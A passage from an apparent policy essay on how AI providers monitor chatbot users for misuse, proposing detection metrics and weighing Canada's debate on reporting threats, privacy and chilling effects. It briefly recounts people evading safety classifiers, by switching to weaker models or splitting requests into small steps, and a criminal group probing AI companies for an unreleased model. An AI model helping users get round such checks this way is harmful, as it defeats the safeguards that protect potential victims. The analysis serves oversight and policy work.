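Many misusers are careless. Some workers in Cambodian scam centers asked ChatGPT for tax advice and gave their occupation as "scammer". OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes two groups, probably working from China, that used ChatGPT to criticize American technology policy. They could have used Chinese open-weight models instead, and OpenAI says it does not know why they didn't.

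Stopping careless people prevents more harm than it used to if AI makes them more dangerous. Anthropic found single operators running attacks on many victims, which a year earlier would have needed a skilled team. It also observed that openly malicious requests often come from less sophisticated users, which partly supports the objection that catching careless people achieves little because they are the least dangerous.

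The strongest models are also harder to replace. A Russian-speaking criminal group attacked about thirty AI companies in four days while looking for a way into an unreleased Claude model, but never gained access to it. The group probably would not have gone to such trouble if a free model could do the same work. In another of Anthropic's cases, a researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks while planning bird flu experiments. The researcher used only the weakest Claude models because the classifiers on stronger ones blocked the work, and Anthropic judged that the help was mostly clerical.

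Request-level filters produced that result. Account-level monitoring can add to it by catching people who get past the filters in small steps, as the Yemeni group did. Monitoring should be most useful against long technical projects on the best models and least useful against social media posts, which many models can write. It will also become less useful for any given task once an open-weight model can do that task well.

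### What providers could publish

Outsiders could judge monitoring much better if providers published four performance measures, with separate figures for fraud, weapons and other kinds of misuse.

The most useful measure would be recall on planted test accounts, meaning the share of them that the provider catches. An outside evaluator would open accounts that imitate misuse over several months, without telling the provider's reviewers. Esvelt's team tested DNA firms in a similar way. If a provider caught 70 of 100 planted accounts, its true recall on such accounts would probably lie between 60 and 78 percent. This measure is limited because testers can imitate only the misuse they think of.

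A provider could also estimate how much misuse it misses by comparing two detection methods. Suppose one finds 200 misusers, the other finds 150, and 60 appear on both lists. The second method has caught 30 percent of the people on the first list. If it also catches 30 percent of all misusers, the 150 it found imply a total of about 500, of whom the two methods together missed about 210. This estimate is reliable only if the methods are independent. Careful misusers may evade both, in which case the true total is higher.

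Providers should publish how often two reviewers reach the same decision about an account when neither sees the other's answer. Simple agreement can flatter them. If each reviewer clears 95 percent of accounts, they will agree about 90.5 percent of the time even if they choose at random. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure, corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

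With 95 percent agreement, kappa is only 0.47, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance.

The share of flags that reviewers confirm would indicate how many innocent people the system exposes to review, if the company explains what counts as confirmation. A company can raise this share by flagging only the most obvious cases, so it means little without recall, the share of actual misuse that the system flags.

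Providers should measure time to detection from the first harmful activity to their response, and they should include the accounts they never caught. Suppose a provider catches 40 of 100 planted accounts within 10 days and another 30 between days 11 and 60, but misses the rest. The median time to detection is at most 10 days for the 70 accounts it caught, but more than 10 days for all 100, because 60 were still active after day 10. Providers should also report how long banned users take to return, since a calculation like the one by Clymer and colleagues depends on it.

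None of these figures measures harm directly. Fraud is common enough to count, so a provider could estimate the harm from it more directly by randomly assigning new accounts to an old or an improved monitor, then comparing how often phone numbers and web addresses from each group appear in victims' complaints. A fraudster banned from one group might open a new account and be assigned to the other, so the provider would have to count returning users in their original group.

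## Whether the monitoring is fair to users

An experiment like that could show that monitoring prevents fraud, but not whether it is fair to the innocent people whose conversations the provider searches. The Tumbler Ridge shooting started a public debate about this in Canada, and many of the clearest statements on each side come from that debate.

### The argument over looking and reporting

The B.C. government (2026) says self-regulation is not keeping people safe and wants a national threshold above which companies must report credible threats of violence. Its case is strongest when a company's employees have already reviewed a user's account and banned the user. By then the user has lost much of their privacy, and not reporting the threat mainly keeps the information from people who might prevent an attack.

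According to The Star's *When chatbots are used to plan violence* (2026), Marple, a former OpenAI investigator, would require chatbot companies to file suspicious activity reports, as banks do. He says a real threat is in some ways easier to recognize in a conversation than in a web search because the user writes more. He may be right, but banks are a discouraging model because law enforcement seems to follow up on only a small share of their reports.

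Two weeks after the shooting, McGill University researchers Owen and Hayes (2026) wrote to Canadian ministers. In *Scoping AI Chatbots into a revised Online Harms Act*, they asked for a regulator that could require chatbot companies to assess risks, publish plans for reducing them, and disclose when they contact the police. But they warned against starting with mandatory reports, which they said would make companies search and disclose private conversations on a large scale and would help only once harm was close. OpenAI had said that over-enforcement could hurt young people if, for example, police arrived at their door unannounced. Owen and Hayes found this concern "not entirely unreasonable", but did not think a company should settle it alone.

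The main argument against a duty to monitor chats is that they are private. Geist, in *Why the Online Harms Act is the Wrong Way*, points out that a social media post can reach a large audience, while normally only the user and the provider can see a prompt. Canada's previous online harms bill, C-63, exempted private messages and did not require platforms to search for harmful content, apart from material that sexually victimizes children. The government added these protections after critics attacked a 2021 proposal for monitoring and rapid reports to the police. Geist sees little difference between typing something into a chatbot and typing it into a search engine, a text message or an email, so he thinks all of them should have similar safeguards.

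Civil-liberties groups also worry about what companies will do to avoid penalties. The Canadian Civil Liberties Association said in June that the duties in Bill C-34 were so broad that companies would be tempted to over-comply at the expense of privacy and free expression. Luke Neilson of the Justice Centre for Constitutional Freedoms argues in an Epoch Times article that companies will have to monitor everything to interrupt every user who expresses an intention to kill, and that fines of up to 3 percent of global revenue will push them to send doubtful cases to the police.

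Neilson's first point is weaker than it sounds. A chatbot already has to process every message to answer it, so a request-level filter could interrupt the user without keeping a record or showing the conversation to an employee. His second point is more serious, although the bill as introduced only requires companies to disclose any criteria they have for contacting the police.

Others would accept monitoring for a few very severe dangers. The legal scholar Lior (2026) proposes a duty to warn that would apply only after an automated system flags a user and people review the case. The duty could begin with the most serious and credible threats. Canada's privacy commissioner, Philippe Dufresne, likewise told Global News that the country must protect people from imminent harm while respecting privacy and setting appropriate thresholds.

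A narrow reporting rule may not change much. Calgary law professor Emily Laidlaw wants police to hear about real concerns even when an attack is not imminent, but calls reporting every suspicion "just not workable" in The Canadian Press' *Why forcing AI firms to report online threats may not be simple* (2026). She expected a legal standard would probably differ little from the policy OpenAI said it already had, under which the company did not report the Tumbler Ridge account.

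A provider that reports only a few people still has to check millions of conversations to find the rare credible threat. To narrow the search too, it would have to limit the subjects it scores, the records it keeps and the employees who can read them.

### A purchase, a diary or a therapist

People who disagree about monitoring often compare chats to different things. Some compare a chat to a purchase, where the supplier should notice if a customer is assembling something dangerous, and others to a diary, which nobody else should read. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, an American digital rights group, makes the diary comparison when it argues that police need a warrant for chat logs, but it does not discuss providers' own monitoring. An important difference is that a chatbot, unlike a diary, can help its user write malware.

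The comparison with a therapist supports arguments both for and against monitoring. Therapists keep what patients tell them confidential, but under *Tarasoff* they may also have to protect a potential victim. Christakis (2026) observes in *You Trust Your Chatbot With Everything. Should You?* that people talk to chatbots as they once talked only to a doctor, a lawyer or a diary, while the law treats the conversation as an ordinary record. A duty to warn would therefore subject chatbot users to the main exception to a therapist's confidentiality without giving them that confidentiality.

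Much of the disagreement comes from treating all chats alike. When the plumber asks for a telephone script, the model would be making a tool for the fraud, so the provider has the same reason as any supplier to care how its product is used. The provider is more like the therapist when someone writes that they hate their former boss, because the model supplies nothing. A provider could reasonably monitor what its models supply over several months. It could keep what people confess for a much shorter time and act on it only when someone seems to be in danger.

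### Whether users have agreed

A shopper who buys pseudoephedrine shows identification at the counter, so the record-keeping is hard to miss. Chatbot users get much less warning. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reports that every provider in a study of consumer chatbots lets people access users' conversations for purposes such as safety or enforcement. Of the chatbots studied, only Google's Gemini prominently warned users not to enter anything they would not want a reviewer to see.

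Research cited in *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots* (2025) suggests that most users don't understand providers' terms and don't trust providers to use their data responsibly. Canadian regulators found that many ChatGPT users did not know OpenAI was training its models on their conversations, according to LiveWire Calgary's *Privacy commissioners’ report on OpenAI emphasizes Calgarians’ need for better online safety* (2026). Training on conversations is different from monitoring them, but there is little reason to think people understand monitoring better.

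In 2025, OpenAI disclosed in the middle of a long blog post about mental health that it might report users to the police (Al-Sibai, *People Are Furious That OpenAI Is Reporting ChatGPT Conversations to Law Enforcement*). The angry reaction suggests that many readers did not think they had agreed to this. A short notice when someone opens an account would be a better basis for consent, though still a weak one for people who need the service for work.

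### Whether a company should judge intent

Robert Diab, a law professor at Thompson Rivers University, does not think AI companies are in a position to predict violence. Professionals who assess threats consider a person's psychiatric and criminal history and access to weapons, and still find the task difficult. In Tumbler Ridge, the police knew about the attacker's mental health crises and had once seized guns from the household, then returned them after the lawful owner petitioned. Diab points out in *Should AI Companies Be Compelled to Report Violent Threats?* that OpenAI had only the conversations.

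One reply is that a company that lacks context should tell someone who has it. The company would only need to decide whether the police or a specialist should compare the conversation with what they already knew, not whether the user was going to kill anyone. But this lowers the standard for a report, so more innocent people would come to the attention of the police. Diab considers sending reports to an independent agency of threat assessors instead. He concludes that this might reduce over-reporting, but the agency would still depend on companies scanning millions of private conversations.

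Companies already judge intent whenever they ban someone for planning violence. A law against judging intent would prevent them from enforcing their own rules, so the practical dispute is about who sets the standard for these judgments and who reviews them.

### Whether people censor themselves

The best-known evidence comes from Wikipedia. In June 2013, newspapers began publishing Edward Snowden's documents about secret internet surveillance by the US National Security Agency. *Chilling Effects* (Penney, 2016) examined whether people then avoided Wikipedia articles that might attract the government's attention.

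Penney took 48 articles that matched a Department of Homeland Security list of terrorism keywords, such as "dirty bomb" and "suicide attack". Together they received 81 million views between January 2012 and August 2014. A separate group of 415 internet users rated how sensitive each topic was. Average monthly views fell by about 19 percent after the disclosures, but an average cannot separate a sudden drop from a decline that was already under way. Penney therefore fitted this model to the monthly totals:

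views = starting level + a × months since the start + b × (1 after June 2013, 0 before) + c × months since June 2013 + error

Here, a is the earlier trend, b is the sudden change in June 2013, and c is the change in the trend afterward. A chilling effect should make b negative, and a lasting effect should make c negative too.

| Articles | Estimated drop in June 2013 |
|---|---|
| All 48 on terrorism | 34% |
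| The same without the article on Hamas | 24% |
| The 30 that raised most privacy concern | 26%, or 25% after a statistical correction |
| Domestic security agencies and related topics | 19%, or 7% after the correction (neither statistically significant) |
| All of English Wikipedia | 15% |

Penney excluded the Hamas article because two wars in Gaza had sharply increased its readership. Views of the remaining articles rose by about 41,000 a month before June 2013 and fell by about 26,000 a month afterward.

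The drop attributable to surveillance is smaller than the headline figures. A fall in readership across the whole site that month accounts for more than half of the 24 percent drop. Readership of the most sensitive articles fell further than that of the articles on domestic security, by 7 percentage points before the correction and 18 after it. A statistically significant drop in one group but not in another also does not prove that the groups differ.

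The Signpost's *Recent research* (2017), a review in Wikipedia's community newspaper, praised Penney's care but noted that the study counted only desktop views while readers were moving to phones. That shift could explain part of the long decline, though probably not a sudden drop in one month. The domestic security articles showed no comparable change in trend. Penney also acknowledges that the study had no true control group and that people might have read the same material elsewhere. An earlier study by Marthews and Tucker found a 5 percent fall in Google searches for sensitive terms.

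These results are moderate evidence that some people avoid lawful reading when they think the government is watching. The effect on chatbot users could be smaller, because a provider's monitoring usually puts only their account at risk. It could also be larger, because people can read Wikipedia without logging in, while a chatbot account may hold their name and a year of conversations.

Surveys give conflicting impressions of how much AI users confide in chatbots. In a survey by the chatbot company ChatOn, 54 percent said they avoid sharing sensitive personal information, according to ISE Magazine's *How Americans Rely on AI Chatbots*. But in DuckDuckGo's *56% of AI enthusiasts (and a third of all users) tell chatbots*, 32 percent of AI users said they had told a chatbot something they kept from close friends, parents or medical professionals. DuckDuckGo markets itself on privacy. PPC Land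 reports that the company surveyed 1,944 American adults from an online panel and did not weight the results.

Neither survey can isolate the effect of monitoring. People who confide in chatbots may do so partly because they don't know that anyone might read what they write. A provider could test this by showing a clear notice to a random half of its new users and comparing how many in each half later raise sensitive subjects. If 5 percent of users normally raise them, the provider would need about 6,700 people in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a fall to 4 percent.

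### People who ask because they need help

Suppose a woman's partner has choked her. Over several weeks she asks a chatbot how long choking takes to cause lasting damage, what counts as self-defense, and how to leave the house without him knowing. These questions are a sudden change from how she normally uses it, and a monitor might flag them as preparations to attack him. Closing her account would cut off a source of help, and if her partner reads her email, a notice explaining why could put her in danger.

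Many people turn to a chatbot because it seems less likely to judge them. One participant in Imagining the Digital Future Center's *The Rise of AI Companions* (2026) found it easier to ask a chatbot questions about worries and family problems. Diab expects that fear of being reported to the police will change or end such conversations, much as Justice Clark expected it would in therapy.

That silence could do a lot of harm. Suppose a million users a year would tell a chatbot about violent or suicidal thoughts, but 1 percent of them stay silent because they fear being reported. If the chatbot would have prevented a death in one of every 2,000 of those cases, five more people would die each year. In the earlier example, reporting every credible threat prevented 1.5 attacks a year, so reporting could lead to about as many deaths as it prevents. These figures are invented, and the silence could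 even save lives if chatbots make some distressed people worse.

A provider can reduce users' fear of being reported by stating exactly what it will not report. Someone considering suicide, for example, needs to know before starting to type whether the provider will refer them to the police. According to Tech Issues Today, OpenAI said it was not referring self-harm cases to the police because the conversations are unusually private and a police visit can do harm.

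### Who gets flagged by mistake

Marple notes that false alarms can come from fiction writers, people engaged in fantasy, and researchers who invent convincing threats to test chatbots. Monitoring for shifts in behavior can also wrongly flag journalists, whose subjects change with the news, and people in crisis, whose habits may change suddenly.

A single threshold can treat these groups very differently. Suppose a provider flags anyone whose weekly number of sensitive requests exceeds their own average by more than 3. If the counts follow a bell curve, with a standard deviation of 1 for most users and 1.5 for journalists, an innocent journalist is about 17 times as likely to be flagged:

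| Rule | Most users wrongly flagged each week | Journalists wrongly flagged each week | Misusing journalists caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flag everyone at 3 above average | 1 in 740 | 1 in 44 | 75% |
| Flag journalists at 4.5 above average instead | 1 in 740 | 1 in 740 | 37% |

The last column assumes that misuse adds four requests a week. Raising the threshold for journalists makes false alarms as common for them as for other users, but it halves the share of misuse caught among journalists. It also gives criminals a reason to pose as journalists. A better remedy is to keep the lower threshold and have a reviewer consider the user's work before anything happens to the account.

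A classifier trained mostly on fluent English could misread non-native speakers when they choose a blunt word where a fluent speaker would choose a softer one, or when they switch languages in the middle of a conversation. These users may also find it harder to write a persuasive appeal.

It is hard to say how often monitoring makes more mistakes about one group of users than another. Azarafrooz counted false alarms on harmless work that resembled attacks, but did not compare groups of people. Christakis found that the criteria, numbers and error rates behind police referrals are almost entirely hidden from the public. The total number of bans does not show how mistakes are distributed among groups.

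Providers could test for unequal treatment without asking users about their jobs or nationality. They could take 1,000 innocent account histories, have language learners rewrite them, and run both versions through the monitor. If it flagged 20 of the originals and 60 of the rewrites, the difference would be far too large to be chance.

### Conditions that more people could accept

Monitoring would avoid many of these objections if it had published rules, a limited purpose, a human decision before serious action, a real way to appeal and an outside audit. Regulated suppliers do not consistently meet these conditions either.

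| Condition | Large US drug distributors | US banks | AI providers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published rules | The settlement is public, but pharmacies' thresholds are secret | The law is public, but banks must hide each report from the customer | Usage policies are public, but most thresholds are secret |
| Limited purpose | Yes, preventing diversion of controlled drugs | Loosely, since hundreds of agencies can search the reports | Varies, since usage policies cover much more than severe dangers |
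| Human decision | Not always, since AmerisourceBergen cancels flagged lines automatically | Usually, before a report | Before OpenAI's police referrals, but probably not before most of Anthropic's bans |
| Appeal | Pharmacies can request a higher threshold, but patients cannot | Not against a report the customer doesn't know about | Yes, against bans |
| Outside audit | Yes, by the settlement's independent monitor | Yes, by government examiners | Little that the public can see |

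AI providers compare reasonably well on appeals, at least in their written policies, and worst on outside audits. An auditor could read a random sample of flagged accounts, including those that reviewers cleared, and publish how often the provider was wrong. This would expose some conversations to another reader, so the sample should be small and leave out names.

Opponents come closest to agreeing on disclosure. Geist wants a law requiring companies to disclose their safety policies and how they enforce them, and Owen and Hayes want a regulator to know when companies contact the police. The safety plans in Bill C-34 would provide some of this information if Parliament passes the bill.

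No audit would satisfy someone who objects to the scanning itself. JCCF's *New report warns against government-controlled Artificial Intelligence in Canada* accepts targeted safety measures but says people must be free to use AI "without fear of routine monitoring". Only a chat that the provider cannot read would fully answer this objection. According to Christakis, Meta launched such a mode for conversations with its AI in WhatsApp in May 2026.

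Such a mode would make consent to monitoring more meaningful, because users who stayed in ordinary chats would have had an alternative. Criminals could also choose it, but a provider could limit the danger by offering unreadable chats only with models too weak to help much with weapons or cyberattacks, and monitoring the stronger ones. People could then confide in a chatbot without a stranger reading what they wrote, but the provider would not see if someone described plans for a shooting in an unreadable chat.
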